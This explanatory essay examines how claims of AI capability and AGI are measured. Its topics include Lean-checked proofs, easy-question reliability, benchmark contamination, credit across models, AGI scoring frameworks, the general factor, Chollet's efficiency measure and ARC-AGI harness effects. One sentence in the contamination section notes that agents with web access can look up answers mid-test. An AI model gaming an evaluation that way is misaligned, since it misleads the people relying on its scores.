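Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries. In 5,000 tries it has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one solution, and a perfect checker will pick it out. But a checker that passes 1 percent of wrong answers will accept about 50 of them along with about five right ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 9 percent chance of being correct. Programming has this problem to some degree, since a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.

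Checking each step also makes very long work possible. The theorems in Alpöge's release depend on 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas, by Rubinstein's count. If these went unchecked and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 23 percent. A model doesn't need even that low an error rate, which no human author achieves, if Lean rejects its mistakes as it works.

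Human checking is far slower. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

Checking a proof by computer gives certainty only about what the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper found that the computer-checked proof, in Lean, did not correspond to the written proof that accompanied it, so even if the Lean proof is valid, the written one may not be.

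A success in mathematics therefore gives more reason to expect successes in other fields with quick and reliable checks than in fields without them. Designing faster software is a good candidate, because anyone can time it. It may take years to learn whether a treatment for depression or a housing policy was good, and experts may disagree even then. How hard people find a problem is a poor guide to whether AI will solve it. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Williams, while many easier jobs remain undone.

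A model that learns to reason on problems with checkable answers may get better at other problems too, as skill at one language task carried over to the next. Developers can also build better checks for fields that lack them. Testing models in those fields would show whether their skill extends that far, though in some fields grading the answers will be the hardest part.

Theoretical physics lies somewhere in between, because its calculations have definite answers but usually no program can certify them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. This capability claim is much more complete than the one about the Riemann hypothesis, because it includes a named model, a fixed list of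 tasks, a price and a success rate. With only 50 problems, the success rate is still a bit uncertain, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 89 percent to nearly 100.

Several of the answers first looked wrong because the model had found errors in the human solutions. That is strong evidence of skill, but it also means the answer key was less accurate than the system it was meant to measure. If graders recheck only the answers that disagree with the key, they will correct the score upwards and miss any wrong answer that matches a wrong key. The test also used well-defined problems, so somebody had already decided what to calculate, which can be much of the work in physics.

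### Best and dependable performance

The Riemann proof shows what a system can do at its best. People who want to rely on a system also need to know how often it fails at easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the team developed them from questions that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best of the 18 models they tested got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

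If a model always failed on the same 3 percent of questions and never on the others, repeating the test would leave its score at 97 percent. If it had an independent 3 percent chance of failing each time, it would get five tries in a row right with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent. The real figure is close to this, though partly by coincidence, because it mixes repeats with variants. Still, many of the errors clearly change from one attempt to the next, so a user can't avoid them by learning which questions to keep away from.

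Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. So a model may be a good deal more reliable on written work than its overall score suggests. The team based each question on a mistake some model had made, so the exam is weighted toward weak spots, and models would probably fail less often on a random sample of easy questions.

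Small error rates matter most in long tasks. If a system has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at each of 20 independent steps, and any one failure ruins the job, it will finish the job about 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰). To finish nine such jobs in ten, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 percent of the time.

In practice, a system can often go back and fix its errors. If a check catches nine errors in ten, never rejects good work, and lets the system retry each step until it passes, the chance of completing a 20-step task correctly rises from 54 percent to about 94 percent, with no improvement in the model itself. This is another reason to be careful about generalizing from mathematics to other fields. A model with the same error rate per step could finish a huge proof but fail a 20-step errand, because Lean catches the errors in the proof and the errand has no such check.

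### Contaminated tests

A test is contaminated when a model had access to the questions or answers beforehand. If 40 of 100 questions leaked into a model's training data, and it gets all of those right but only half of the rest, it will score 70 percent, even though it would score 50 percent on new questions of the same kind. Removing exact copies from the training data doesn't fully solve this, because a discussion or translation of a question can still reveal the answer. Agents with web access can also look up answers during the test.

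Open problems are a good defence against memorisation. No valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed to memorise, so memory alone can't explain the result. The model did know a great deal of published mathematics, as any number theorist must. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, made a similar point about an OpenAI model that disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May. Quanta quotes him as saying that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that he thinks no human should get credit for the solution itself.

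For ordinary benchmarks, testers can use unpublished questions, as Chandra and colleagues did, or vary the questions, as the Google team did. Both defences become less effective once developers can see the questions and train on similar ones, so a score from the week a test appears is better evidence than the same score a year later.

### Credit for work by several systems

In August 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in a finite time. Scientific American described them as using Anthropic's language models. According to the programmer Simon Willison, they had spent almost a year on the problem and used both Claude and Codex extensively, running Codex mainly with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who read only the first account would credit the whole proof to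 Claude. The proof is better evidence of what two experts can do with access to both companies' models than of what either model can do alone.

Bylines are weak evidence of how much of the work an AI did, because they reflect company policies about credit. Quanta reports that OpenAI has published its recent mathematical results with the company as sole author, Anthropic has listed Claude, and Google DeepMind still lists people. OpenAI told the magazine that one such paper had no names on it because it came from "everyone at OpenAI", so people may have worked on a paper that lists no human authors.

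It is easy to make the same mistake by combining different models' results from 2026. An OpenAI model disproved the geometry conjecture in May. In July, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, after a mathematician suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. GPT-6 Astra did the physics calculations, and an unreleased Claude model worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Crediting all these successes to "AI" implies a single system that nobody has tested. If three models each solve 50 out of 100 problems and together solve 90, a person who always chose the right model could solve about 90 percent, but no single model solves more than 50 percent.

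Researchers can learn how much each part contributed by removing one at a time and running the task again. This is easy enough with a benchmark and a harness, but hardly possible when two mathematicians have worked with AI models for a year, because they already know the answer and can't redo the work from scratch with only one model.

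## Generality as breadth across kinds of task

Measuring a single system's breadth means deciding which kinds of task count, how well the system must do each one, and how many it may fail. The three main proposals for doing this, two of them from Google DeepMind, can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

### Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions of AGI and proposes a framework, "Levels of AGI". The framework rates a system's performance against people's and classes the system as narrow (it does one clearly defined set of tasks) or general (it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The table gives the levels with some of the paper's examples, whose placements are approximate and mostly date from 2023.

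| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
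| 4: Exceptional (once "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the highest level it reaches on most tasks, and they rate autonomy on a separate scale. In September 2023 the best language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level. They were still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so their overall rating was Emerging AGI.

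The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so testers would compare a system's written English with that of fluent, literate people. This can set a standard that hardly any human could meet. If the tasks include contract law, accounting and bridge design, for example, a Competent AGI has to match the median lawyer, accountant and engineer.

The difficulty of the standard depends on the list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open. They also don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they say it will probably be very high but below 100 percent. A system that is Competent at 70 percent of tasks is a Competent AGI if "most" tasks means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if it means 80 percent. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do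 and the system can't.

The framework has no level between narrow and general, so it can't be used to distinguish a system that does five kinds of task from one that does fifty. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses several levels of generality instead.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

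| Ability | Includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
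| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The abilities break down into narrower ones. Four of the ten points for reasoning, for example, are for induction, or working out a rule from examples. The sample questions range from whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread to what shape a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule has. Graders have no fixed set of questions. They use the best tests available at the time and judge whether the system can do the task, so two graders could give the same system different totals.

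GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because its weights don't change while people use it. Developers often work around this by giving a model long records to read at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The six weeks of work on the Riemann hypothesis suggest that a model can now contribute to a project of that length, although Alpöge kept track of the work throughout.

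A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and most graduates would presumably score less. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore doesn't mean it was 57 percent of the way to an ordinary educated person. Without scores for a sample of graduates, nobody can tell how far it was from a typical one.

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the points GPT-5 had lost and concluded that ordinary engineering would probably recover all of them except those for memory storage, which needed a breakthrough. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that newer models had made him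 more confident. However, a model with full marks on the other nine abilities and 6 out of 10 for memory storage would score 96, so the forecast could come true while the model still had a serious memory problem.

Newer models are still uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a mathematics test), 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks) and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench (office workflows). These percentages aren't on a common scale, since most people would score close to zero on the mathematics test but might do quite well on the office tasks. To measure how uneven Astra is compared with a person, testers would need human scores on all four tests.

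### Measuring people on the same tasks

The third proposal, from Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind in 2026, is mainly about collecting those human scores. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

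The list differs from the Hendrycks one in ways that could change a result. Hendrycks gives mathematics a tenth of the score and has no separate heading for metacognition, while this list includes metacognition as a faculty but not mathematics. A system that is excellent at mathematics but can't recognize when a problem is beyond its ability would probably do better under Hendrycks.

Under the protocol, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, which puts all ten faculties on one scale. This comparison group is less demanding than the skilled adults in "Levels of AGI", so a system that writes contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers could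 pass against the first group and fail against the second.

So far this is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues have published profiles of only hypothetical systems, and they say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition still lack good tests.

They say a system has significant weaknesses if it falls below the human median on even one faculty. Most people would fit that description too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them (0.5¹⁰). If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, the share would be one in eleven. Being above the median on everything is therefore a much higher standard than being as capable as a typical person.

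### Ways of combining the scores

Suppose system A scores 60 on each of ten abilities, and system B scores 100 on six and 0 on the other four.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 0 |
| Minimum | 60 | 0 |
| Abilities scoring at least 50 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Abilities scoring at least 70 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The last row is close to the "most tasks" rule in "Levels of AGI". If "most" means more than half and a system needs 70 to pass, B gets the rating and A doesn't pass on any ability. The two systems tie under one rule, and each wins under a different one of the others.

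The right rule depends on the claim. If someone claims that a system matches people across all mental work, a score of zero on any kind of task refutes the claim, so the minimum score is the natural choice. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a strict version that requires a system's worst result in every family of tests to reach a threshold.

For a claim about useful work, it is better to average the scores, weighting each ability by the value of the work that depends on it, because an employer can give B the jobs it does well and hire people for the rest. For a claim about danger, the score on the dangerous skill matters most. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang gave a definition, test or threshold when declaring that AGI was here, so readers cannot tell which rule would apply to their claims.

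Zeros matter less in practice than they do in the geometric mean. Suppose each score is the percentage chance that the system correctly does the part of a job that needs that ability, and that the parts are independent. On a job that needs two abilities picked at random, A succeeds 36 percent of the time and B 33 percent. On a job that needs seven, B always fails and A succeeds less than 3 percent of the time. B is also more predictable, so a user who knows its scores can avoid giving it jobs it will fail.

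Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing one rule. He applies a range of averages to the Hendrycks scores, from the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more than the geometric mean does, and then averages the results. GPT-5 gets 24 percent and GPT-4 gets 7 percent. In support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning test, about 10 to 18 percent, are much closer to 24 percent than to the simple average. This could easily be a coincidence, since there are only two models and he chose the range of averages himself.

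The stricter averages are also very sensitive to details of the calculation. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, although its zero for memory storage should make the mean 0. He gets 16 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas working. If he had used 1 percent instead, the mean would have been about 39.

The overall score also depends on how the list divides up abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Merging them would give GPT-5 a score of 20 for memory and raise its true geometric mean from 0 to about 54, with no change to the model. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 61. A full profile of scores avoids these problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing one alongside the total. They give the example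 of a system that scores 90 percent overall but would be severely limited because it has no long-term memory storage.

### Abilities as a cluster

Reynolds objects to simple averages for a different reason. He argues that general intelligence is a "homeostatic property cluster", a term from the philosophy of science for a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism maintains them. The standard example is a biological species, whose members resemble one another because of shared ancestry and interbreeding. In a person, good planning can make up for poor memory when they are tired, and memory lets reasoning build on earlier work. On his account, a system with all ten abilities but none of this mutual support would have a good ability profile without being generally intelligent.

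The first of two changes to the scoring is to weight abilities by how much the others depend on them. Reynolds offers illustrative weights, drawn mainly from human data: 14 percent for reasoning, 13 each for knowledge and mathematics, 12 each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8 each for vision and hearing, 7 each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6 for speed. These weights don't support his argument, because he says that a system with no memory storage is missing something essential but gives storage less weight than the equal-weight scheme does. His weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64.

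The second change is to test whether abilities last. Reynolds would repeat the tests after delays and with supports removed, check whether the system still knows things it learned days earlier, and see whether it corrects its own mistakes. The check on learning is the most useful, because in a single session a system can seem to have learned something when the information is just still in its context. Repeating an ordinary reasoning test a day later would show less, because a model with fixed weights and the same harness should do about as well on both days.

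His measure of whether a profile is stable is flawed because it uses the correlation between the old and new scores. If every score fell by half, the correlation would still be perfect and the system would count as completely stable.

The argument about mutual support is more convincing than these measures. It also suggests weakening or strengthening one ability to see what happens to the rest, an experiment Reynolds expects laboratories to run eventually.

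### The common factor

If abilities support one another, scores on different tests should rise and fall together. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores do, and he explained it with a single underlying "general intelligence". To look for such a pattern, researchers use factor analysis, which finds the one number per person, or per model, that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in all the scores. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the largest share that one number can account for is:

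(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If ten tests correlate with one another at 0.5, a general factor accounts for 55 percent of the variation in scores, which is in the usual human range. The figures for AI models are mostly higher, including the 75 and 90 percent already mentioned. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation across 12 tests.

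A strong common factor can appear even if no general ability exists. Suppose a model's score on each of ten tests is the sum of its size and a separate skill that affects only that test, and size contributes three times as much variance as each skill. Any two tests then have a correlation of 0.75, and the common factor accounts for 77.5 percent of the variation, slightly more than the real figure for 156 models. Yet improving a model's skill at one test would not improve its scores on the other nine.

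Model size is a plausible explanation for the common factor across tests. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that models' abilities closely track the computing power used to train them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* adds that developers train on overlapping data and tune their models to the same well-known benchmarks. It also cites a 1916 argument by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson that a common factor will appear whenever different tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills.

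If more computing power improves everything at once, the training method is general. That is important, and a believer in general ability could call it a kind of generality. But it wouldn't show that a model's skill at one task helps with another that its training left out. To test for that, researchers could compare models of the same size and date, since in the imaginary case the correlations would then disappear. They could also train a model further on one skill and see whether others improved.

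The common factor also can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model does, scores on that test don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. The remaining tests could then show a perfect common factor even though the models completely lacked memory storage.

The factor may be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onwards. The paper tentatively suggests that newer models trained to reason step by step have become more specialised, but four models are far too few to establish this, as it acknowledges. Saturation could also lower the percentage, because scores that are all close to the maximum differ mostly by chance.

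### Whether human abilities are the right list

The Hendrycks and DeepMind lists both come from research on people. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that researchers disagree so much about what intelligence is that tests of it are an unreliable basis for judging AI, and that it is better to assess generality directly.

Tests designed for people can also measure something different in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test that psychologists use to measure reasoning. When the models got the same puzzles as text descriptions, the best of them scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. A low score suggests weak reasoning in a person with normal eyesight, but in these models it mostly reflected poor vision, so it would be a mistake to record it as a measure of their reasoning.

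One reply is that the categories only need to describe what people can do. Claiming that a system is AGI means claiming that it matches people, so a list of human abilities is the right standard even if the system works differently inside. Burnell and colleagues take this view and assess what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. They accept that AI systems have some abilities people lack, such as perceiving text without seeing or hearing it. Leaving these out may understate what a system can do, but it doesn't affect whether the system matches people.

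This is a good defence of the list but not of short tests. A psychologist can give someone a ten-minute memory test and draw conclusions about their memory in general, because decades of data show that people who do well on it usually do well on other memory tasks. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI systems. Morris and colleagues say that researchers should check whether human tests suit machines before using them, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that they still need evidence linking each faculty to real work. Until that evidence exists, testers need many varied tasks for each ability, because a high score on one task doesn't show that a system would do well on the others.

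### Training for the list

Once a test's list of tasks is public, developers can train for it. Suppose a test covers 10 of 100 kinds of task, and a developer trains a model until it scores 100 on those 10 while still scoring 40 on the other 90. Its test score is 100, but its average across all 100 kinds is 46.

The usual defences against memorised answers, such as the reworded questions Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, wouldn't help in the example because the model really can do those 10 kinds of task.

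The "living benchmark" that Morris and colleagues propose is a better answer, because testers keep adding new kinds of task. If they picked 10 kinds at random from all 100 after training had finished, the model's expected score would be 46, which is its true average. But nobody has a complete list to pick from, so testers have to invent the new tasks, and they may think of the same ones that the developers did.

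Training a system on a list of tasks doesn't necessarily invalidate a claim of breadth. A system trained on every kind of mental work that people do, and able to do all of them well, would have the breadth that a claim of AGI requires. It might still fail at a new kind of work.

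## Generality as the ability to learn new tasks

Some researchers think the most important weakness of AI systems is their difficulty with new kinds of work. They consider a system general if it learns new skills quickly, regardless of how many it already has. A person new to a trade may be useless on the first day and competent within months, but a test of their existing skills on that first day would not show this ability to learn.

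François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, developed this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Aguilera Briones compares Chollet's definition with "Levels of AGI" and the ten-ability battery and concludes that the three measure different quantities, so better data wouldn't make them agree.

### Chollet's definition

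Chollet thinks that skill alone says little about intelligence, because a developer can get it from unlimited practice or by building in the answers. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into skill. In simplified form:

intelligence = average, over all tasks in the scope, of GD / (P + E)

Chollet's measure of intelligence is an average over a set of tasks, called the scope. He argues that a claim about intelligence means little unless it specifies a scope, and he is mainly interested in the tasks that people can learn.

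GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond the practice. It is 0 if the simplest solution that fits the practice also works on the test, and 1 if the practice doesn't help at all. P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system had before practising. E is experience, the amount of information about the solution that the system receives while practising. Information that the system fails to absorb and has to receive again counts twice, so slow learners build up more experience.

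Suppose two programs learn a new card game and both win 60 percent of their games against the same opponents. Program A needed a million practice games and program B needed 200. Let GD be 0.5 and P be 0.1 for both, with E at 4.9 for A and 0.4 for B. A then scores 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 and B scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, although they would get the same result on a test of skill. Now suppose the designers of a third program built in most of the strategy, so that P is 0.9 and E is 0.1, with GD still at 0.5. It scores 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, half as much as B, even though it needed the least practice.

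Some real systems are a little like program B. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. It solved 44 percent of a public set from the first of Chollet's tests. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a general model released in October 2026, scored 22.7 percent on that test, according to *Results*, the table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The comparison is rough because the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. Vakde's model is useless for anything else, and he says that every concept in the test puzzles appears in the practice ones. It learned efficiently, but over a tiny scope and with little generalisation difficulty.

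How efficiently a system learns matters more for a new product or a new disease, where nobody has a million examples to practise on, than for work that already exists in large amounts, such as translating contracts. For that existing work, an employer could fairly argue that efficiency doesn't matter, because a business pays for the skill and not for how the system acquired it.

The biggest practical difficulty is estimating P. A leading language model trains on trillions of words, thousands of times more than a person encounters in a lifetime, so a puzzle that is new to people may resemble something in the model's training data.

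### Legg and Hutter's measure

Twelve years before Chollet, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had proposed a measure based on performance in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent, π, that acts in an environment, μ, and receives rewards. Its intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complex ones. A 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8, and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024.

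Nobody can compute this number. Knowing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which. The length also depends on the programming language, so two people using different languages could rank the same agents differently.

Learning matters in Legg and Hutter's measure too, since an agent has to work out what each environment rewards, but the measure deducts nothing for prior knowledge. If a designer stored good moves for many simple environments in the agent, it would earn more reward there and score higher. On Chollet's measure, the stored moves would add to P and could lower the score.

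Chollet's full formula also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so it is no easier to compute exactly. Both measures need practical substitutes. One candidate for Legg and Hutter's measure is the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe. The AGI Society describes it as measuring how agents adapt to interactive environments that a program generates. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, as a substitute for his own measure.

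### The first two ARC tests

A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow". The solver gets a new grid and must produce the matching second grid exactly. Chollet tried to hold prior knowledge constant by using only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. He gave each puzzle its own rule so that a system couldn't succeed by memorising answers.

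The test remained unsolved for five years. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only about 5 percent in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5 percent using an enormous amount of computing. Several models scored 98.5 percent in 2026.

ARC-AGI-1 also had a flaw. Programs could solve a good share of its puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations, which is not what Chollet meant by intelligence. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, left out puzzles that could be solved this way and often combined several rules in one puzzle. o3 initially scored about 3 percent on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest, which set tight computing limits, solved 24 percent of the hidden puzzles at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this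 year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent and that three other teams passed 85.

These scores bear on Aguilera Briones's conclusion that Chollet's approach did not support a claim that current systems are AGI. He relied on evidence from 2024 and 2025, including the 24 percent figure, so that part of his assessment needs redoing.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions at each step. The agent gets no explanation of the rules, the goal or which shapes are objects, so it has to experiment, form a theory of how the game works, guess what counts as winning, and plan. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, and developers can see only some of them.

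ARC Prize scores the games by how many actions the agent needs. This roughly measures E in Chollet's formula, because each action adds to the agent's experience of the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the comparison group as about 500 members of the public, whom the testers did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent scores 100 percent if it completes every level without exceeding that level's baseline.

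Human testers averaged less than 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 because anyone who gets stuck on a level loses points and can't earn them back by finishing another level quickly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent. Headlines that compared a model's score with a "human" 100 percent therefore exaggerated how far behind the models were.

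Models were still far behind at first, with a best verified score of 0.51 percent at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, although the GPT-5.6 family had scored up to 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so skill at the static puzzles didn't guarantee skill at the games. Later in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed this to better logical reasoning. By autumn, ARC Prize was testing models in two harnesses.

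| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures come from ARC Prize and Faisal. Zvi Mowshowitz gives Fable's standard score as 79 percent in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness that produced Fable's 97.7, but its figures for the other three models match their adapter scores.

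With the adapter, the first Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison is demanding because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize says it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes, which it used to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next.

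### Why the harness changed the score

In July, OpenAI's engineers examined the standard harness because they were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly play simple games even though it had solved open problems in mathematics. They found two causes. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

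ARC Prize's adapter makes similar changes, and with them Astra needed little reasoning before each move. It scored 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result at any setting in the standard harness.

If the aim is to test whether a model can learn a new game, this looks mostly like a flaw in the standard harness, since the human testers didn't lose their train of thought after every move. The adapter is hard to call outside help because it gives the model no code, strategy or information about the games. It also doesn't produce high scores by itself. Sol got only 38.3 percent with much the same settings, on games that seem to have been easier for it than the hidden ones.

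ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness too. The harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass under them. It also tests whether a model can pick out what is worth writing down, a skill an agent needs on any job too long for its memory. Models seem to differ in this skill, since Fable lost 16 points without its adapter and Gemini lost 48. But part of that difference could come from the software. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had been using an older OpenAI-style interface without some features of Claude's.

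Model comparisons should use scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, even though the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase.

Other harnesses do give outside help. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it. By their own count, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99 percent on the public games. Months earlier, the best models had been scoring under 1 percent on the hidden games. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result. The instruction to write and test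 a program is a good strategy that people worked out beforehand, so in Chollet's terms it belongs in P.

The same is true of much of the engineering in the 2026 contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses an open Chinese model and scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard for the games. The agent tries short runs of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful scripts in its own files. Nobody trains its weights on the test games, although one version switches to a different set of weights after six hours. The agent does learn each game, but Frieder attributes its performance to many complementary design and training choices, and people made those choices with ARC in mind.

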